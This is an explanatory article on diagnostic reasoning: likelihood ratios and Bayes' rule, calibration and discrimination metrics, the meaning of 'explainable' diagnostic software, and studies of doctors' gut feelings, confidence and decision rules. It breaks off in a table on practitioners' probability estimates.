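# Stated confidence and reasons in diagnostic algorithms, compared with doctors' intuition

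## Probability, confidence and explanation in diagnosis

A diagnostic algorithm is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that takes a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results and returns the diseases that could account for them. Many attach a probability to each disease, and some also give reasons for their diagnosis or for the test or treatment they propose. Doctors diagnose partly by explicit reasoning and partly by intuition, which means reaching a judgement without being aware of the reasons for it. Comparing algorithms with doctors requires some probability, ways to score stated confidence, and careful use of the word "explanation".

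A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Suppose an adult sees a general practitioner about a sore throat and a fever. The most likely cause is a virus, and the main bacterial cause is group A streptococcus ("strep throat"). Glandular fever is less likely, and an abscess beside the tonsil is rare. Antibiotics shorten a streptococcal infection and reduce the risk of complications such as rheumatic fever, but they don't work against viruses. A throat culture can usually tell the two apart, but the result takes a day or two, so the doctor often has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics based on the probability of streptococcus.

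### Updating a probability

The pre-test probability is the chance that the patient has the disease before the doctor takes a particular finding or test result into account, and the post-test probability is the chance afterwards. *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care* (Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues, 2011), a review that pooled 21 studies of adults with sore throats, gives the pre-test probability of strep throat as about 5 to 10% in adults and 20 to 25% in children.

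The likelihood ratio links them. It is how much more often a finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. In the pooled studies, 57% of patients with strep had a whitish discharge (exudate) on the tonsils or throat, compared with 26% of those without strep. Dividing 57% by 26% gives a ratio of 2.2. The absence of a finding also has a ratio. Exudate was absent in 43% of patients with strep and 74% of those without, which gives 0.58. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

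The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and odds *o* convert back to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). Bayes' rule, the theorem behind all this, then takes a short form:

$$\text{post-test odds} = \text{pre-test odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

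Take a patient with a 20% chance of some disease and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 6.

1. Convert to odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. Multiply by the ratio: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.
3. Convert back: 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60.

The chance of disease has risen from 20% to 60%. (Multiplying the probability itself by 6 would give an impossible 120%.) Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 have the disease and 80 do not. If the finding occurs in 60% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it, a ratio of 6, then 12 patients with the disease and 8 without it have the finding. Of these 20 patients, 12 have the disease, which is 60%.

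The probability of disease after a test depends on the probability before it as well as on the result. Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease*, describe a 70-year-old man with mild memory trouble whose doctor puts the chance of Alzheimer's at 20%. A brain scan showing shrinkage in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, has a likelihood ratio of 3.10 and raises the probability to 44%. A normal scan, with a ratio of 0.35, lowers it to 8%. For another man, who starts at 70%, the same two results lead to 88% and 45%. The first man's probability after a scan showing shrinkage is therefore about the same as the second man's after a normal scan. The calculation requires a starting probability, but Hazan and colleagues note that clinicians tend not to formally put a number on their first impression.

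A doctor can multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings together only if the findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. The Centor score, the most widely recognised rule for sore throats, gives one point each for exudate on the tonsils, tender glands at the front of the neck, a history of fever, and the absence of a cough. Aalbers and colleagues report separate ratios of 2.20, 1.65, 1.65 and 1.46 for these signs, which multiply to about 8.7, but the measured ratio for patients with all four was 3.85. From a pre-test probability of 20%, the probability of strep would be 69% using the multiplied ratio and 49% using the measured one. The pooled figures come from partly different sets of studies, but the likeliest reason for most of the gap is that the signs tend to occur together, so the fourth adds little once the doctor has seen the other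 three.

### Calibration and discrimination

A probability can be the product of flawless arithmetic and still be wrong, because the inputs were wrong. The only way to find out is to collect many cases and compare the figures with what happened. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it with a condition that has to hold at every level of confidence *p* from 0 to 1:

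$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of 100 diagnoses given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 62 are, the program or doctor that gave them is overconfident by 18 percentage points. The test applies to groups of cases, so a single wrong diagnosis given at 80% confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, since one in five such diagnoses should be wrong.

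Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* that an overconfident doctor may stop considering other diagnoses too early, while an underconfident one may order unnecessary tests.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have a disease than to those who don't, whatever the exact figures are. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of sick people a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also be used for confidence in a diagnosis,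 with right and wrong answers in place of sick and healthy patients.

A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a program that ignores its input. If 60% of cases are positive and the program gives every case a 60% probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so a doctor could not use it to tell two patients apart. Conversely, a system could state 90% confidence whenever its diagnosis is right and 80% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC would be 1, because every right diagnosis gets a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it would be poorly calibrated, because its 80% diagnoses are never correct.

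Real models come closer to the second case than one might expect. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had compared on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would flag 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice as many as the 110 flagged by QRISK2-2011. The AUROCs don't reflect this difference. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning models still leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

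Calibration also depends on where people use a model. The Centor score comes from a group of patients of whom about 17% had strep. Aalbers and colleagues pooled later studies and found no significant difference overall between the number of infections the score predicted and the number that occurred. But for patients with two or three points, it predicted 43% too many infections in studies where strep was rarer than in the original group and 23% too few where it was more common. These errors arise because the score has the original group's pre-test probability built in, which is wrong for a clinic where strep is rarer or more common.

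### Scoring a set of probabilities

Two summary numbers appear throughout the research. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened (or the diagnosis was right) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A diagnosis given at 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the 100 diagnoses above, with 62 right, average 0.268. Stating 62% each time would have scored 0.236, and the difference is the square of the 18-point gap between 80% and 62%. Even stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the score for the overconfident 80%.

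The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and it shifts with how common the disease is, which makes scores from different groups of patients hard to compare. The expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration. It sorts the cases into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

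$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in band *m*, acc is the share of those cases that are right, and conf is their average confidence. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example with nine pictures that a program has labelled as cat, dog or toad. The pictures are sorted into five confidence bands, and the lowest two are empty.

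| Confidence band | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The total is about 0.10. Most of it comes from the top band, where the program was surest and got one of three wrong.

The ECE has weaknesses that matter for diagnosis. Its value depends on the choice of bands. With ten bands instead of five, the ECE for the same nine pictures is about 0.18 (counting a confidence of exactly 0.7 in the lower band). It is also based only on the top entry of each list, as Pavlovic explains. Suppose two programs both put a viral sore throat first at 60%, but one gives strep 35% and the other gives it 5%. A doctor considering antibiotics would treat those lists very differently, but the difference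 doesn't affect the ECE.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply all three measures to a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.911, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. They then adjusted the probabilities with a formula that keeps every patient in the same order. The ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, although these figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the formula was fitted to the same women it was scored on. The AUROC stayed at 0.911 because it depends only on the order. Dividing every probability by 100 would also leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at very high risk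 would then look safe.

### What "explainable" can mean

A doctor can use a good confidence figure to judge how far to rely on an answer, but not to learn why the software gave it. People who ask for "explainable" diagnostic software want to know why, but they use the word for three different properties.

Some diagnostic models are simple enough to read. The Centor score is an extreme case, since anyone can see the four signs, add the points and know exactly how the result came about. A reader could also work out in advance what would change it. For example, the same patient without a fever would score one point lower.

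Another kind of explanation is produced after the answer. A large neural network may combine millions of numbers to reach a diagnosis, and nobody can read them like a score sheet. Developers therefore add a separate explanation, such as a coloured overlay marking the areas of an X-ray that most influenced the diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons generated by a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces its answer word by word). Researchers call such an explanation faithful only if it identifies the factors that actually produced the diagnosis, which it may not do.

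An explanation is a justification that a colleague could check, such as "Three of the four Centor criteria are present, and three is the guideline's threshold for considering antibiotics." A second doctor can examine the throat and look up the guideline without knowing anything about the software.

An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. A program might base its diagnosis on an irrelevant mark on an image, then print a textbook argument for the same diagnosis. A colleague who checked the argument would find it sound, but it would still be a false account of how the program reached its result. A method can also be readable without justifying its result. For example, the Centor score adds a point if the patient has no cough but doesn't explain why that makes a bacterial infection more likely. Which property matters depends on the purpose. An engineer looking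 for a fault needs to know what the program actually used, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe may care more about whether the argument is sound.

People's reasoning cannot be inspected directly either. The Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can state the rule they use. A doctor's gut feeling that a patient is seriously ill may be of this kind. If so, a doctor asked for reasons may give an account made up afterwards, and its faithfulness would be in doubt, as it is for a program's explanation. But a hunch that is hard to explain is not necessarily knowledge. Researchers can measure the discrimination and calibration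 of doctors' hunches, as they do for a machine, to find out whether the hunches are right more often than chance and whether doctors can tell the good ones from the bad.

That leaves three questions. What probabilities and reasons can a diagnostic system give for its answer, and how far can they be trusted? How do they compare with a doctor's intuition? Do doctors make better decisions when they see a system's confidence and reasons?

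## How doctors reach a judgement they cannot fully explain

Doctors often have a diagnosis in mind well before they finish asking questions. Gruppen and colleagues (1988) found that primary care doctors had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the main complaint alone. Pelaccia and colleagues (2014) filmed emergency physicians with head-mounted cameras and then interviewed them about the recordings. The physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and three-quarters in the first five minutes of the encounter.

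### From cues to a diagnosis

Suppose a man in his sixties walks into a consulting room grey and sweating, with a fist pressed to his chest. These signs resemble those of heart attacks the doctor has seen or read about, so that diagnosis comes to mind without a deliberate search. One or two others may come with it, such as a clot in the lung or a tear in the main artery. The doctor can check this short list, called a differential diagnosis, with an electrocardiogram or with questions that help distinguish between the diseases. But if the match is convincing or the waiting room is full, the doctor may decide without checking.

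Doctors can describe how they check a judgement more easily than how they first reach it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains the first step using a definition from the psychologist Herbert Simon. A cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, a nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who sees that a friend is tired, and neither needs to know which features led to the judgement.

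Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), whose work Kahneman and Klein describe, studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say at first how they did it, but the researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and identified a range of cues. Some had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme for new staff. So a judgement that nobody can explain at first may still depend on cues that other people can find and teach.

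### Fast thinking, slow thinking and missing knowledge

Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and limited by how much a person can hold in mind at once. A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents first, but the correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students tested at leading American universities got it wrong because they didn't check their first answer.

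Doctors form diagnostic hypotheses with System 1 and test them with System 2. Many writers on medical error conclude that wrong diagnoses come mainly from System 1 biases, and that doctors should learn to recognise these biases and slow down. They most often mention premature closure, settling on a diagnosis before collecting the information that would overturn it. Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors and found a cognitive bias in about 68 of them.

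In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues accept that doctors reason through two processes but put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic skill. On their account, System 1 is rapid retrieval from experience and System 2 applies formal knowledge, so either can fail when the doctor doesn't know enough.

Several experiments suggest that fast thinking is not the main cause of diagnostic errors. Sherbino and colleagues (2012) found that doctors spent less time on the cases they got right, though this is weak evidence by itself because easy cases are both quicker and more often right. Three other experiments provide stronger evidence. Researchers told some participants to go as fast as possible and others to be careful and thorough, and this made no difference to accuracy. Only extreme time pressure, with repeated warnings that they were falling behind, made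 novices less accurate. In three studies, courses on recognising biases did not improve the diagnoses of medical students or residents (doctors in specialist training). In another experiment, doctors became more accurate when they used a checklist of 25 diseases that could explain the case, but not significantly so when they used one with questions about whether they had considered the flaws of intuitive thinking.

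Doctors do have biases. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues (2014), doctors who had read media information about a disease later misdiagnosed similar-looking cases as that disease. But in two dermatology studies, an earlier example helped people when the new case was the same disease, so retrieval from memory produces correct guesses as well as wrong ones. Counting biases after the event is also unreliable. When Zwaan and colleagues (2016) asked experts on diagnostic error to find biases in written accounts of doctors' reasoning, the experts agreed on almost none. They found twice as many in the same reasoning when they learned that the diagnosis was wrong. Hindsight may also have inflated Graber's 68%.

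Reconsidering a diagnosis is of limited use to a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let residents revise their quick first diagnoses. The residents had made errors in about half the cases, and they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those. Structured reflection, in which doctors list the findings that don't fit and look for alternatives, works better, but mostly when the doctor already knows enough to solve the case. No study has established what share of errors comes from bias rather than ignorance, and many errors probably involve both.

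### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuitions served them well. They set out to argue but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Feeling certain does not make up for the lack of either condition, because people also feel sure of bad intuitions.

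Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment overall. They also cite a review by Shanteau (1992), who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and occupations in which they perform poorly, and put physicians on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". A doctor may have real skill at one diagnosis and little at another, and can't easily tell where the boundary is.

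Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. An infection produces early signs, the nurse watches the same babies for hours, and a blood test soon shows whether the baby is infected. General practice partly meets the first condition and often fails the second. Most viral sore throats get better without treatment, so a doctor who suspects strep and prescribes antibiotics will usually see the patient recover, whether or not the hunch was right. Serious illness is rare, and a doctor who misses it may never find out, because the patient goes straight to hospital. Cancer can take months to become apparent, and by then the doctor may have forgotten the first impression.

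Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

### Gut feelings in general practice

*Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care* (2026) reports that up to 98% of general practitioners (GPs) in surveys name intuition as their main way of recognising possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (2009), Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues held four focus groups with 28 Dutch GPs to find out what they meant by intuition. The moderator asked about "non-analytical" thinking and avoided the phrase "gut feelings", but every group soon brought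 it up.

The GPs described two feelings. A sense of alarm is the feeling that something is wrong, although the doctor has no objective argument for it. The doctor is unsure how the illness will develop and feels a need to act. Some GPs felt alarm in the stomach or as a faster heartbeat. A sense of reassurance is the feeling of being sure about the outlook and the treatment, even without a definite diagnosis. Doctors often noticed this feeling only when they looked back.

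Both came from comparing the patient with what the GPs expected from the disease or from that particular person. The GPs said that a case "fits" or "does not fit". One said that patients usually describe their problems in the same way, and that a doctor takes notice when this changes. Knowing the patient therefore mattered a great deal. Anger or dislike could interfere, and some GPs overrode their feelings in favour of explicit reasons.

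One GP described a man with tightness in his chest but none of the usual signs of heart disease. The GP had a bad feeling and referred him to hospital. The man was having a heart attack. The GP added that it wouldn't matter if the next four patients referred had nothing wrong with them. Accepting that many false alarms may be sensible when the disease can kill, but anecdotes like this are a poor measure of accuracy because one dramatic success is easier to remember than four false alarms.

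#### The Spanish measurements

Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, also counted false alarms. They asked 155 Spanish GPs to complete a gut-feelings questionnaire straight after seeing adults with a new complaint, 1,487 patients in all. The GPs felt alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. The researchers searched the medical records for new diagnoses of cancer or other serious disease. Of the 1,385 patients they could follow, 64 (4.6%) had such a diagnosis within two months and 116 within six.

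| Measure of the sense of alarm | Meaning | At 2 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of seriously ill patients who had alarmed the GP | 59.3% | 49.1% |
| Specificity | Share of other patients who had not | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms followed by a serious diagnosis | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of patients without an alarm who had no serious diagnosis | 97.5% | 94.5% |
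| Likelihood ratio | How much more often alarm occurred in seriously ill patients | 2.8 | 2.4 |

At two months, a GP's alarm raised the probability of serious disease from 4.6% to about 12%, and reassurance lowered it to 2.4%. About seven in eight alarms were false, and the GPs had felt no alarm about roughly 26 of the 64 patients who turned out to be seriously ill. The negative predictive value was 97.5%, only slightly higher than the 95.4% of cases in which a doctor who felt reassured about every patient would have been right.

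Alarm was still informative. It was more common with older patients and those who had a symptom associated with cancer, which could have explained its link with serious disease. But the link hardly weakened when the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms, sex, and the type and length of the visit. The adjustment for symptoms was crude, however, because it treated all the symptoms on a list that included cough and constipation as equivalent.

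Three other features of the study make its figures uncertain. The GPs knew that researchers were studying their gut feelings, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. They also ordered more tests and referrals after feeling alarm, which made them more likely to find disease in those patients. Only nine of the 116 serious diagnoses were cancers, too few to draw conclusions about cancer alone.

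#### Gut feelings about cancer

Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) combined the results of four studies in a meta-analysis, *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, and found that the odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

| Patients | Cancer with a gut feeling | Cancer without one | Odds ratio |
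|---|---|---|---|
| Danish general practice | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 6.22 |
| Norwegian general practice | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 6.35 |
| Abdominal symptoms, six European countries | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 4.86 |
| Danish patients referred for possible cancer | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) | 1.94 |

The last group differs from the others because a GP had already referred these patients to a cancer clinic, so even those without a recorded gut feeling had given the doctor some reason to worry. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio rises to 5.43 and the remaining three studies agree closely.

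An odds ratio of 4 or 5 compares the odds of cancer in patients who gave the doctor a bad feeling with the odds in those who didn't. It is easy to confuse with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often doctors had that feeling about patients with and without cancer. For any sign that points towards disease, the odds ratio is larger than the likelihood ratio. In the Norwegian study the odds ratio was 6.35, but the same counts give a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, close to the Spanish figure. Most of the patients who worried their doctors did not have cancer. The share who did has ranged from 3% to 35% across studies, according to *Gut instinct for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*.

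Some of that range must come from researchers counting different things. A few asked about a gut feeling and others about a suspicion of cancer, which a doctor may have for explicit reasons. Unintended weight loss, one of the most common triggers, is a textbook warning sign. The Norwegian GPs also investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling and 30.6% when they had none, so here too they were more likely to find disease where they suspected it. Denmark and the UK nevertheless accept a GP's gut feeling as grounds for referral to some cancer clinics. A doctor who refers a patient for tests doesn't need to be right most of the time if the tests are safe and affordable.

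Friedemann Smith and colleagues also report a Dutch study in which GPs' hunches improved with experience. When GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs.

#### Serious infection in children

In a Belgian study, *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), doctors recorded two judgements about each of 3,890 children with an acute illness. The first was a clinical impression of whether the illness looked serious from the history and examination. The second was a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Recording both allowed the researchers to look at cases where a doctor's gut feeling contradicted their clinical impression.

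Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. Two of the six had given the doctors a bad feeling, as had 44 children who turned out to be fine. This gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, far above anything in the Spanish study. But serious infection was so rare that a bad feeling raised its probability only from about 0.2% to 4%. The likelihood ratio also depends on just two children, and its confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

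The doctors were responding in large part to the parents. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when parents said that this illness was different from any before. Gut feelings were also more likely when the child was drowsy, was breathing abnormally or had a history of convulsions. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went beyond their clinical assessment, and theirs were no more accurate than those of junior colleagues. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors learn over time to notice the triggers consciously and include them in their ordinary assessment.

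Two later studies of children are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections in England. Gut feelings made doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics and refer the child to hospital, but once the researchers had adjusted for the child's symptoms and signs, the feelings did not predict whether the child would have to come back. These signs included crackles in the chest and fast breathing, so the feeling may have been mostly a reaction to things the doctor could have written down. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department. Alarm among clinicians was only 3.1 times as common for children with a serious bacterial infection as for those without one, and it was least useful when it came from residents. Reassurance was the better guide. Reassurance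 shared by all the clinicians was 8.8 times as common for children without such an infection as for those with one.

### Unaided judgement against written rules

Decision rules like the Centor score for sore throats turn a few findings into a number or a yes-or-no answer. Whether they beat a doctor's own judgement has been disputed since 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing simple statistical formulas with human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 such comparisons, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and people did better in 8.

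Doctors at the bedside have a much better record. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017; abstract in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment*, 2017) reviewed 18 years of articles in a leading emergency medicine journal. They found 171 studies of decision aids but only 21 comparisons with doctors' unaided judgement, some of them published elsewhere. The aid did better in two of the comparisons. Morgenstern (2023) reports in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* that judgement did better in 29%. Some of the comparisons were uneven, because the aids included single laboratory tests and scans as well as formal rules.

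*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers only formal rules that researchers had tested against doctors on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two. In nine of the 36, the rule produced fewer false positives, so most people would judge it better in those comparisons.

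One reason for the conflict is that the studies asked different kinds of question. Meehl's forecasters were predicting things like success at college and violent behaviour, for which every cue is weak. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas do better on such questions because they detect weak cues and apply them the same way every time, which people don't. Goldberg (1970) had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a formula that imitated each clinician. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency. A doctor examining a swollen ankle has stronger cues and so has less need of a formula. But the kind of question can't be the whole explanation, because the results conflict even for throat infections.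 Grove and colleagues found a large advantage for formulas there, while in the studies of strep throat that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, the Centor score was no better than doctors.

The standard for comparing formulas with doctors also differs. A formula can win on overall accuracy, but Sanders and colleagues looked separately at missed cases and at how many patients each method cleared of disease. The PERC rule for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Among 8,138 emergency patients, doctors put 67% at low risk, and 3.0% of those had a clot. The rule cleared only 24%, and 1.3% of those had one. The rule is safer but leads to far more scans. Neither is simply better, because they use different thresholds for clearing a patient. The Wells score, another rule for the same disease, has a threshold close to the doctors'. In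 a study of 7,940 patients, it cleared 69%, of whom 3.2% had a clot, while doctors cleared 68%, of whom 3.1% had one.

Many doctors in these studies had to fill in a form that listed the relevant findings, which can itself improve a diagnosis. Other flaws probably favoured the rules, since researchers often calculated the scores afterwards and may have known which patients were ill. Doctors may also behave differently when their answer doesn't affect the patient's care. In two of three studies of ankle and foot injuries, doctors' judgement seemed to call for fewer X-rays than the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs one. But the doctors probably knew that the patient could have an X-ray whatever they said. In a randomised trial in which the decision counted, doctors using their own judgement X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rules.

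## How well doctors' confidence matches their accuracy

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague, but this only helps if doctors feel less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers give doctors a series of cases, ask for a diagnosis and a confidence rating on each, and compare the ratings with whether the diagnoses were correct. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies that collected such ratings from doctors, nurses and medical students, usually on a scale up to 10 or 100. Only 33 of the studies analysed calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), and 20 of the rest didn't measure accuracy.

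Researchers use the word "calibration" for several measures. Some researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence. Others compare a doctor's confidence in right and wrong answers, which actually measures discrimination. Still others check whether confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, from case to case or from doctor to doctor. The same doctors can do well on one measure and badly on another. Aiyer and colleagues found little evidence of good calibration, whichever measure studies used. Some studies reported overconfidence and others reported underconfidence.

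### Easy cases and hard cases

Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast episode from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes one of each. The easier case was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping pain in the lower abdomen, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. The harder one was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms, but no swelling.

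The doctors received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

The doctors were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. If a rating of 6.4 means 64%, which the doctors may not have intended, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

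More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, and CRICO reports that they were also less likely to consult a colleague. On harder cases, doctors wanted to look things up more often but generally did not ask for more tests or consultations. Similarly, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* reports that residents wanted an additional resource in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

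Higher confidence can still indicate a better chance of being right. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) showed 71 dentists and 181 students seven conditions of the mouth and face. Each case had a short history, a photograph and five possible diagnoses. Each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale was associated with 26.5% higher odds of a correct answer, after adjustment for the case and the participant's age, gender and professional status.

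Average confidence barely changed between conditions, staying between 6.1 and 7.2, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. On the oral cancer case, 63% of answers were right and average confidence was 6.7. The worst mismatch was on facial palsy, a paralysis of one side of the face, where only 35% were right but average confidence was 6.3. Most participants recognised the paralysis, but some chose the wrong side. The healthy side pulls the mouth towards itself, so it can look like the affected one. Someone who makes that mistake has little reason to feel unsure, because the picture seems to fit the diagnosis.

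Specialists' results also vary. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma Detection*, high-confidence diagnoses were right 76 to 80% of the time in all four experience groups. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists had more trouble telling their correct diagnoses from their wrong ones. They listed the true disease among their first three diagnoses in only 42% of cases. On average, they put their chance of being right at 61% in those cases and 55% in the others.

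### Probabilities before and after a test

A rating out of ten is a loose way to express a probability. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary care practitioners for the probability itself. About nine in ten were doctors, many still in training, and the others were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read short scenarios and estimated the chance of a particular disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published research to set the correct ranges.

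One scenario described a 35-year-old smoker with five days of productive cough, worsening breathlessness, a fever of 38.9°C and reduced breath sounds low in the right lung. The disease in question was pneumonia, and the test was a chest X-ray. Another described a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. The disease in question was cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the test was an exercise stress test.

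| | Pneumonia: median estimate | Pneumonia: evidence | Ischaemia: median estimate | Ischaemia: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% | 25–42% | 10% | 1–4.4% |
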